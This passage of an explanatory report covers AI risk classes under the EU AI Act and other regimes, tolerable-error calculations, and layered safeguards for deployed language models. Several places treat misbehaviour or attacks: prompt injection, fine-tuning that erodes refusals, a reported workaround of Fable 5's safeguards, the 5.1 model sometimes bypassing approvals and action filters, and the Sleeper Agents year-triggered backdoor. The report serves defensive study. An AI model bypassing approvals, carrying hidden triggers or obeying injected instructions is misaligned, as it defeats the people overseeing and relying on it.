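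The draft also treats maintenance unevenly. It lists detecting worn parts as a safety function if failing to replace them could directly hurt someone. Yet its examples for roads and gas pipelines put predictive maintenance outside the high-risk class because other safety measures remain in place. The distinction may make engineering sense, since a backup can prevent the harm, but it also means a utility could change its software's class by removing a backup device.

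Under the draft, the adviser can be high-risk only if the member state has identified the utility as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. Two neighbouring plants could therefore run identical software while only one of them runs a high-risk system. A utility may keep its critical-entity status confidential from its suppliers and just require a compliant product in the contract.

The **military intelligence summariser** is excluded at the first check, because the Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. It exists because national security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states, not because these systems are low-risk.

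The exclusion covers only AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry lends the summariser to the police to compile files on suspects, the Act applies to that use, and the law-enforcement part of Annex III may make it high-risk. The exclusion also doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a developer that sells the underlying model on the EU market keeps its duties for the model, including those for systemic risk, even if one of its customers is an army.

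### Other schemes based on use

The US federal government classifies its own uses of AI in a similar way. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such uses, including testing before deployment and impact assessments. The memorandum does not cover private companies or national security systems. The classification depends on what an agency does with an output, so a vendor's advertising matters much less than in Europe. A federal hospital that used a general chat assistant for triage would have to classify that use itself.

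Like Annex III, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, lists areas in which AI may be high-impact, including health care, energy, drinking water, hiring and loans. It exempts certain AI used only for defence or national security. The water-plant adviser would fall within a listed area whether or not it is a safety component, but it would count as high-impact only if it could also seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its product is high-impact. In the EU, the provider makes that assessment itself, and a regulator may later disagree.

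### Why a class isn't an acceptable risk level

Two triage assistants sold in the EU would both be classed as high-risk even if one put 1 in 50 urgent patients in a queue that was too slow and the other made this mistake with 1 in 500. The class doesn't determine whether either assistant is good enough.

Article 9 is the closest that the text in Osborne Clarke's edition comes to setting a limit. The provider must reduce the risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the article gives no figure. Providers must also test their systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. A provider of a triage assistant must therefore choose its own number. The missing standards might eventually supply some figures.

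The duty to choose a threshold in advance is still valuable, because a provider that has committed to an error rate of 1 in 500 can't decide after finding a rate of 1 in 50 that this was acceptable. A hospital can also ask for the threshold and compare it with its own nurses' error rate.

The classes are also a poor guide to how strict that threshold should be. There are only a few, and a small change in wording can move a product from one to another while its faults stay the same. Article 7 of the Act, which governs additions to Annex III, describes risk better. It requires the Commission to consider how widely a system is used, how independently it acts, whether a person can override it and whether the harm is reversible. The Commission must also consider whether the people affected can opt out, how vulnerable they are and how much the system benefits them. A provider or hospital choosing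 a threshold could start from the same factors.

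## Turning a risk class into a tolerable error rate

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk triage assistant has to choose its own error threshold. Nuclear regulators, aircraft certifiers and medical device makers have chosen such thresholds for decades. They usually start from a harm, such as a death, decide how often they will tolerate it, and work back to how often a part may fail. A hospital can do the same with a language model, though it will be much less sure of some of the numbers.

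### Britain's three bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable risk from nuclear power stations. HSE did so, and remarked that this use of "tolerable" was new. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied the idea to hazards in general.

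The framework has three bands. An unacceptable risk is one that no benefit can justify, barring exceptional reasons. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that people ignore similar ones in daily life. Between them is the tolerable band, where people put up with a risk in return for something they value, such as a job, electricity or a water supply. For one person's risk of death in a year, HSE suggests these boundaries:

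- Above 1 in 1,000, the risk is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers.
- Above 1 in 10,000, it is unacceptable for members of the public who bear it for society's benefit.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable for both.

A risk in the tolerable band must also be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A firm has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose a hospital's AI summaries meet the error limit, but some show old blood pressure readings without the time they were taken. Under ALARP, the hospital should still add the times, because doing so costs almost nothing.

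HSE says the upper limits rarely constrain employers, because risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers and 1 in 389,000 service workers died at work. For most employers, the duty to keep reducing risk therefore matters more than the limits.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls all these figures guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks.

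### Medical devices and aircraft

Medical device makers set their own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. Top management must define a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, according to van Vroonhoven in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The policy must consider regulations, international standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' concerns. According to a note in the standard, quoted by Outsourced Pharma (2020), the policy can require the company to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, as low as reasonably achievable, or as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

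The manufacturer writes the resulting criteria into a plan for each device, so that it can later judge the remaining risks objectively. If a risk is still too high and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, it may weigh the risk against the device's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must redesign the device, restrict its use (by excluding vulnerable patients, for example) or abandon it. The manufacturer must also assess all the remaining risks together, because several small risks can add up to a large one.

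Van Vroonhoven describes estimating each risk by splitting the probability of harm into *P*₁, the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and *P*₂, the chance that the situation then hurts someone. For a triage assistant, *P*₁ would be the chance that an urgent patient joins the slow queue, and *P*₂ the chance that the delay injures that patient.

Aviation has more specific targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures by their worst effects. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that may injure passengers should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that seriously injures or kills a few people, and about once in a billion for one that kills several, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Industrial plants use a comparable scale, called safety integrity levels, for protective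 equipment.

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from Concorde and the British rules that followed it. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a combined limit was impractical, so the officials assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each one per billion flight hours.

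Certifiers still use this target, which was derived from a round number of failures and a rough share of accidents. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Nor can a manufacturer pass by calculating a probability of 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Under a similar rule, a water utility could not rely on a language model alone to keep a dangerous dose of chlorine from reaching its customers, whatever the model's test score.

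### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must prove that they meet it. AI companies, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. Agencies don't always agree on the limit. American regulators require nuclear operators to keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter.

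Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that governments and developers begin to set such limits for the most advanced models. They distinguish three kinds of threshold:

- A **compute threshold** is an amount of computation used in training, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can measure it early and easily, but it is a poor guide to risk, so it should only select models for closer scrutiny.
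- A **capability threshold** is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Testers can check this more reliably than they can estimate risk.
- A **risk threshold** combines the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model must not raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

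A risk threshold is the only one of these that directly limits harm. It also lets a developer compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget accordingly. Because the threshold doesn't prescribe specific safeguards, the developer can look for cheaper or better ones.

Nobody can estimate these risks well, because past incidents provide little data and the worst events are rare. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more than they do about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A strict threshold also gives companies a reason to estimate low, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend.

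Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them. A developer would first choose a tolerable risk, then trace how a capability could lead to harm to find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. The developer would then rely mainly on that capability threshold. If a later risk estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the developer might have to run deeper tests, or notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release.

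In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often diverge from established risk management and may even undermine it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks, and none of them combined severity with probability.

Developers can rely more on an error threshold when deciding whether to deploy a model for ordinary uses, because they have more outcomes to learn from. A hospital sees thousands of patients and can find out what happened to those who waited too long for care, whereas a developer can't observe a thousand attempted bioweapon attacks.

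### From tolerated harms to an error rate

Four quantities are enough for a first calculation:

- *L* is the number of harms a year that the responsible body will tolerate.
- *N* is the number of uses a year.
- *p* is the harmful-error rate, the share of uses with an error that could cause the harm.
- *h* is the chance that such an error actually leads to harm.

In a year the system makes *N* × *p* harmful errors, and a fraction *h* of them hurt somebody. The expected number of harms is therefore *N* × *p* × *h*. This must not exceed *L*, which gives the highest tolerable error rate:

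*p* ≤ *L* / (*N* × *h*)

The variables *p* and *h* correspond to *P*₁ and *P*₂ in device safety. The inputs below are illustrative, and a real hospital or utility would have to find its own.

| Deployment | *L*, harms tolerated a year | *N*, uses a year | *h*, chance that an error harms | Highest tolerable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage assistant | 1 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 5,000 |
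| Adviser to water-plant operators | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in a million |

In the hospital, harm means a death or lasting injury caused by a delay. With 100,000 uses a year and *h* at 0.05, *N* × *h* is 5,000, so the assistant may make one potentially harmful error in every 5,000 uses. That is 20 errors a year, one of which is expected to cause harm.

This comparison is easy to get wrong because error rates can have different denominators. A provider may report errors per urgent patient, while *N* includes everyone who arrives. If one arrival in ten is urgent, an assistant that misplaces 1 in 500 urgent patients makes a harmful error in 1 in 5,000 uses and just passes. One that misplaces 1 in 50 urgent patients would cause ten harms a year.

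At the water plant, a harm is contamination that makes many households ill. The utility tolerates this once in a thousand years on average, so *L* is 0.001. The resulting error limit is 200 times stricter than the hospital's, even though operators consult the adviser only a tenth as often. If an accident could kill 50 people and HSE's criterion applied, *L* would fall to 1 in 5,000 and *p* to 1 in 5 million. Even those limits would be too high, because the criterion covers the whole site and the adviser could use only part of the allowance.

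The utility would struggle to get a language model's error rate down to 1 in a million, but it could reduce *h* instead. A separate device that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous doses would cut *h* from 0.1 to 0.001 and raise the tolerable error rate to 1 in 10,000. This works only if the device fails independently of the model. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, they may fail at the same time.

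Setting limits for a system that can go wrong in several ways requires dividing *L* among them, as the British officials did for aircraft. If the triage assistant has ten kinds of harmful error, all with the same *h*, dividing *L* equally gives each a limit of 1 in 50,000. The calculated rates are upper limits. Under ALARP, a hospital that has reached 1 in 5,000 would still have to make any cheap improvement.

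### Individual and total risk

Suppose a consumer app with a billion uses a year has the same harmful-error rate as the hospital, 1 in 5,000. Most of its errors do no serious damage, so let *h* be 0.0001. The app makes 200,000 harmful errors and causes 20 harms a year. It would need an error rate of 1 in 100,000, twenty times stricter than the hospital's, to cause no more than one harm a year.

Each user's risk is still low. If 20 million people use the app 50 times a year each, their average risk is one in a million a year. Even if every harm were a death, that would be at HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. A patient who visits the hospital once a year has a risk of 1 in 100,000. An app user's annual risk is therefore a tenth of the patient's, but the app harms twenty times as many people as the hospital does.

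Both comparisons are correct, and a regulator needs both. HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total society won't accept, judging by the political response to events such as railway disasters. A user deciding whether to open the app cares mainly about their own risk. The developer should care about the total, because it could prevent all 20 harms with one improvement to the model.

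A weakness of limiting the total is that the result depends on which uses are counted together. If the developer divided the app into twenty brands with 50 million uses each, every brand would cause one harm a year and pass, but the public would be no safer. Koessler and colleagues give an example of how to avoid this. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards in a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A limit that covers less has to be stricter, and somebody should add up the harms across all the apps built on one model.

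A total also leaves out the good the app does. If it sends 200 people a year to a doctor in time, shutting it down over 20 harms would be a mistake. It is probably sensible to set a firm limit on the risk to each user, and to use the total to decide how much the developer must spend on further precautions.

The average can also hide clusters. An average of twenty harms a year might mean one or two a month, or none for nine years and then 200 after a bad update. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to check for correlated failures across high-stakes uses, because such failures could do severe or catastrophic damage. Some regulators already treat one large accident more severely than several smaller ones that kill the same number of people in total. Under the Dutch nuclear criterion,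 an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

### Why a military use resists a single number

A model that summarises military intelligence can contribute to deaths in two ways. If it reports a threat that isn't there, soldiers may fire on civilians. If it leaves out a real one, the people those soldiers were protecting may die. An army could instruct the model to mention every doubtful sighting, which would reduce omissions but produce more false reports. Strictly limiting only one of these errors could therefore increase total deaths.

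Cautious triage can similarly fill a hospital's beds with mild cases, but the hospital can set a stable limit for each kind of error because its patients this year will resemble last year's. An army's *N* and *h* change with the mission, and the enemy has good reason to make them worse. HSE accepts that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war", and it allows emergency services to take normally intolerable risks for a short time to save lives. For a particular kind of mission, a commander could still set separate limits for false reports and omissions, and compare both with the record of analysts who work without the summariser.

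### Whether guessed inputs are worth using

In the formula, *L* is a decision about what to tolerate. People can object to it, but no measurement can show that it is wrong. *h* is an estimate and may be a bad one, so critics are partly right that the division only makes guesses look scientific.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, and their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), gives good reasons for doubt. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can list in advance how a system may fail, but language models operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Jackson and colleagues also found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Their paper focuses on catastrophes such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control, for which there is the least evidence.

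A hospital can estimate *h* better from its own records. If they show that 200 urgent patients waited too long last year and that the delay harmed 10 of them, *h* is about 0.05. With so few cases, the true value could be between about 0.03 and 0.09, which puts the tolerable error rate between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 9,000. The hospital can start with the stricter rate and revise it as more cases come in. It has to keep checking *h*, because nurses who come to trust the assistant may catch fewer of its errors, which would raise *h* even if the model didn't change.

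Self-interest is harder to deal with, because a provider that wants to sell a product can often find an argument for a smaller *h*. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require outside assessors, with different people estimating each step on the way to harm. A hospital could also insist on fixing *h* before anyone sees the test results.

When the plausible values of *h* differ by a factor of a thousand, the formula is nearly useless, and a water utility would do better to install a protective device with a known failure rate.

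### Harms that do not fit a rate

Some wrongs are unacceptable even when they are rare. If a benefits office refuses a claim because of the claimant's ethnicity, it violates that person's rights, even if it happens only once in a million claims. HSE recognises a similar principle in safety when it says that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit these weapons instead of setting a tolerable amount of harm.

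The formula does not help in such cases, because setting *L* to zero makes the tolerable error rate zero, which no provider can guarantee for a system that makes statistical predictions. The authorities can instead ban the use, as the AI Act does with social scoring, or the deployer can keep the model out of the decision.

Many violations are unintended, however, and counting those helps. The count doesn't excuse any of them, and each victim is still owed a correction and a remedy. But without a count, an office may not notice that its software keeps wronging the same people. Koessler and colleagues concede that discrimination is harder to measure than deaths, but say regulators and companies should develop suitable measures instead of neglecting it.

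Anyone measuring risk should look beyond the average. Between 1994 and 1999, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, below the level the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, who were often young.

A triage assistant's average error rate could hide the same kind of unfairness. Suppose the assistant makes a harmful error in 1 in 500 uses for the tenth of patients who speak little English, and none for anyone else. Its average error rate is 1 in 5,000, which meets the hospital's limit. If the hospital applied the limit to each group separately, the error rate for patients who speak little English would be ten times too high.

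## Adjusting safeguards around the same model

A hospital that tolerates one harmful error in 5,000 uses can try to reach that rate by adjusting the safeguards around its supplier's model, though it can't rebuild the model itself. The supplier can adjust more of these safeguards than the hospital can. The seven adjustable layers are listed here from the one closest to the model's weights outwards.

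| Layer | What it changes | Who usually controls it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights, for one product or customer | Developer, sometimes with the customer's data | Repairs one behaviour and damages another |
| Run-time instructions | The text the model reads before each request | Whoever builds the system | The model follows some other text instead |
| Input and output filters | Which requests reach the model and which answers reach the user | Developer; the system's builder can add more | They block harmless requests or miss harmful ones |
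| Verified access | Who gets which set of safeguards | Developer | A stolen login, or a dishonest insider |
| Tool permissions | What the system can read or operate | Deployer | Staff grant more access than the task needs |
| Abstention | When the system declines to answer | Developer and deployer | The model is wrong and confident |
| Human review | Which outputs a person checks first | Deployer | Reviewers have too many cases or too little time |

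### Further training and instructions

Further training is the only layer of safeguards that can repair a fault in the model's weights. For example, a hospital's supplier could train the model on thousands of patient files that each contain two blood pressure readings, and reward it for reporting the later one. Developers also train or adapt models for whole groups of customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for US national-security agencies.

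The side effects of further training are hard to predict. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two chat models further on ordinary, harmless data, and both then refused fewer dangerous requests. A hospital that customises a model therefore needs to repeat the developer's safety tests as well as its own.

Instructions are much easier to adjust. The system's builder writes a text, usually called a system prompt, that the model reads before every conversation. The hospital's version might tell the model to include the time of every reading. Changing the prompt takes minutes and affects no other customer. But an instruction makes a behaviour more likely and doesn't guarantee it. The model also reads the patient's file and the nurse's question, and either may lead it to act differently. Outsiders can also plant instructions in a document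 that the model will later process, an attack known as prompt injection.

### Safety policies that a model reads

Most developers train a model to refuse the same requests for everyone. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues instead trained models to follow a safety policy written in plain language in the system prompt, so that an authorised customer could change what the model refuses by editing the policy. A game studio, for example, might permit violent scenes that a language-learning app forbids.

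Zhang and colleagues generated many policies, collected several answers to each request, and trained models to give answers that were helpful and within the given policy. They then wrote a test with five realistic policies and 40 requests for each. Every answer gets a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, multiplied by +1 if the answer follows the policy and by −1 if it doesn't. A refusal therefore scores about zero, and a helpful answer to a forbidden request scores below zero. The trained models did better than models that only had the policy and some worked examples in their prompt.

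The score is useful for comparing models, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether a model is safe enough, because one good answer cancels out one forbidden answer. Hardly anyone would accept that where a forbidden answer could injure a patient.

A builder can also give the policy to a separate filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two such filters, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, which anyone can download. The filter receives a policy and a piece of text, works out whether the text breaks the policy, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, the filter had to apply several policies to the same text, and an answer counted only if every verdict was right. The larger filter succeeded about 46% of the time, slightly ahead of the much bigger GPT-5 at about 43%. Accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these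 scores. For example, a filter that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. A water utility or hospital would want to know the error rate for its own policy, and even 86% accuracy would be poor for that use.

OpenAI also acknowledged that a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the expense. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced filters that read a customer's policy and can either give an immediate verdict or reason first. On free-form policies, they were competitive with leading reasoning models and took a fraction of the time.

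*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a two-stage system. The first stage checks the model's internal activity during every exchange, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run that type of filter on everything, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. However, its rules are fixed in training, so changing them means retraining the filter.

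A trained filter probably suits the model-wide limits on weapons and cyberattacks, which change rarely and have to withstand determined attackers. A filter that reads its policy at run time is probably a better fit for a deployment's own rules, which a hospital, for example, may want to revise after every incident.

### Where to set a filter's cut-off

Most filters score each request, and somebody has to choose the score at which the filter blocks a request. Let *p* be the probability that answering a request leads to harm. Let C_refuse be the loss from wrongly refusing a harmless request, and C_miss the loss from answering a harmful one.

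Blocking is a mistake only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_refuse. Answering is a mistake only if the request was harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. The filter should block when answering costs more:

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_refuse

Rearranged, this gives the cut-off:

*p* > C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_miss)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the cut-off is 0.01, and the filter should block a request even if it is 98% likely to be innocent. If a missed harm is only 4 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.20. Two products can use these different cut-offs with the same model, without any change to its weights.

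The formula works only with calibrated scores. A filter is calibrated if, among the requests it scores at 0.01, about 1 in 100 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. Many filters rank requests well but aren't calibrated. If only 1 in 1,000 requests scored at 0.01 are harmful, a filter with a cut-off of 0.01 blocks far too many requests.

Calibration is hardest to check at the low scores that matter for severe harms. If a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.01, about 10 should be harmful, but a tester who labels them might find 5 or 18 by chance. For a harm a million times worse than a wrong refusal, nobody could collect enough examples to check the cut-off. Blocking the whole topic is cruder but doesn't depend on these scores.

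Calibration also depends on who is asking. Suppose a question about a lethal dose has a 2% chance of being harmful in a consumer app, but only about a 0.2% chance in a hospital, where doctors ask it and harmful intent is less common. With a cut-off of 1%, the app should block the question and the hospital should answer it, even if both weigh mistakes the same way. A filter calibrated on the app's users would overestimate the risk in the hospital and block the question there too.

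Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a case of this trade-off. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filter blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but judged that missing a single dangerous request could be catastrophic, because the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. The alternative was to delay the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

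Blocked questions went to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. This fallback makes a wrong refusal less harmful because the user still gets an answer. If it lowers C_refuse from 1 to 0.5 while C_miss stays at 99, the cut-off drops from 0.01 to about 0.005. A company with a good fallback can therefore justify a stricter filter, provided the weaker model can't supply the same harmful help.

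In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training examples and retrained the filter. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now usually answered questions about symptoms or laboratory results itself, although questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic deliberately kept a safety margin, so the filter still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

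A filter may block fewer requests because it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more lenient. Anthropic attributes the drop to better distinctions and checked that the new filter still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research requests. To confirm this, an outsider would need to know what share of harmful requests got through before and after the change.

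### One model, two sets of safeguards

A developer can deploy the same weights with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November versions differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2's filters block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing code that exploits a flaw. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable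 5.1. Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust.

Security teams that want Mythos 5.2 apply to be vetted by Anthropic, which divided its vetting programme into three tiers so that teams can request the access their work needs (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Life scientists have a separate programme, whose filters permit professional research while every other safeguard stays in place. OpenAI similarly offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls (*Life Science Research Special Access Program*).

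Vetting lowers *p* in the cut-off formula. A request for a working exploit might have a 2% chance of being malicious if it comes from an anonymous account, but 0.1% if it comes from a hospital's security team. Vetting doesn't reduce the damage from a missed harm, so the method depends on keeping the wrong people out of trusted accounts. Anthropic therefore continues to monitor use after it grants access. It retains data from Mythos for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

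Some customers can use Mythos without passing the vetting. Pogorelec notes that companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can run Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The product's narrow design partly replaces vetting because customers can't use it to ask the model arbitrary questions.

Because the weights are the same, any difference in test scores measures the effect of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of software tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On a scientific benchmark in November, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 percentage points. The safeguards seem to affect ordinary users little outside the restricted topics, but they can still interfere unexpectedly. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate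 a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on each task in which its safeguards intervened.

The fallback creates a problem for deployers that these scores don't show. A hospital assistant built on Fable 5.2 may pass a toxicology question to Opus 5, which exposes patients to the errors of both models, so the hospital has to measure both. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also says that companies using the model through Anthropic's API must set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, a nurse may get no answer.

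A problem with one deployment's safeguards can also interrupt access to the other. In the summer of 2026, a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls, and customers temporarily lost access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence that the filter would block unreported ones.

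### What the system is allowed to touch

A deployer can filter the model's text and use tool permissions to limit its actions. For example, the water plant can let its adviser read flow meters but not control the pumps. If the adviser suggests a wrong chlorine dose, it takes effect only if an operator enters it.

The deployer should enforce such limits in its own software, for example by giving the model an account that lacks permission to change the dose, so that they don't depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic's tests found that the 5.1 model could still sometimes bypass approvals and the automatic filters that decide whether an action may go ahead without a person's consent.

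Permissions tend to accumulate. A utility may give an AI system access to its maintenance system for one project and forget to remove it. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If an AI system can both read outside email and place orders, for instance, any stranger can try to influence its purchases by emailing it.

### Abstention and human review

A system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person when it might otherwise answer badly. Language models often guess because their tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a level *t*, and that state the penalty for a mistake. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points,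 so guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. A consumer app could set *t* at 0.5 and a hospital at 0.99, using the same model.

This has the same weakness as the filter's cut-off. It works if the model is correct about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The outdated blood pressure would get through, because it is a real number from the file and nothing would lower the model's confidence in it.

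Cases the system doesn't handle usually go to a person, whose review may become less careful as the number of cases grows. If the hospital assistant refers 5% of its 100,000 yearly cases, a nurse sees about 14 a day and can read each one. At 40%, the nurse sees about 110 a day and may review them only superficially. A deployer that refers more cases to make results safer should therefore check how many errors the reviewers still catch at the higher volume.

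### Tuning a system to a chosen error rate

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to decide how many cases the assistant should refer. The method treats the model as a black box and adjusts a single setting outside it until the error rate is low enough.

The hospital collects *n* past cases for which it knows the right answer, called the calibration set. It chooses a setting that makes the assistant refer more patients to a nurse as it rises. An error means that an urgent patient joins the slow queue without a nurse having looked at the case. For each possible setting, the hospital counts the errors, *k*, that the assistant would have made on the calibration set. It then picks the lowest setting that satisfies

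(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the tolerable error rate. The extra 1 on top treats the next patient, whose outcome nobody knows yet, as if the assistant will get that case wrong. With this correction, the probability of an error on the next case is at most *α*, whatever the model's faults. The method requires that raising the setting never adds errors, which holds here because a referral can only remove an unreviewed mistake.

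The guarantee needs a lot of data. At the hospital's limit of 1 in 5,000, the calibration set must contain at least 4,999 cases. With fewer, the method would send every patient to the nurse. With exactly 4,999, the assistant may not make any errors on them, and with 49,999 it may make nine. The water plant's limit of 1 in a million would take 999,999 labelled cases, or about a century of consultations at 10,000 a year.

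The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. More exactly, the new and old cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A flu epidemic or a new version of the model breaks this assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to a changed mix of cases, but the hospital would have to know how the mix had changed. Attackers are a worse problem because they look for requests unlike those the filter has handled before. The method therefore suits triage errors much better than deliberate misuse.

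The guarantee also does not protect each group of patients, because it is an average. The hospital could calibrate separately for patients who speak little English, but it would then need 4,999 cases from that group alone.

### Faults that pass through every layer

Fable and Mythos would both report the old blood pressure. Neither set of safeguards corrects that fault, and most of the layers can only limit its consequences. Further training might remove it, but only after someone notices it.

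Some faults appear only under particular conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and tests that never mentioned 2024 would have missed the fault. The lesson also applies to faults that nobody planted, because a hospital or a utility supplies conditions that the developer may never have tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that misaligned behaviour confined to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

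Layers can also fail together. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 difficult cases, and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous answer gets past both layers once in 10,000 cases. If the filter misses half of the dangerous answers the model gives in these cases, one gets through once in 200 cases, which is fifty times as often as multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

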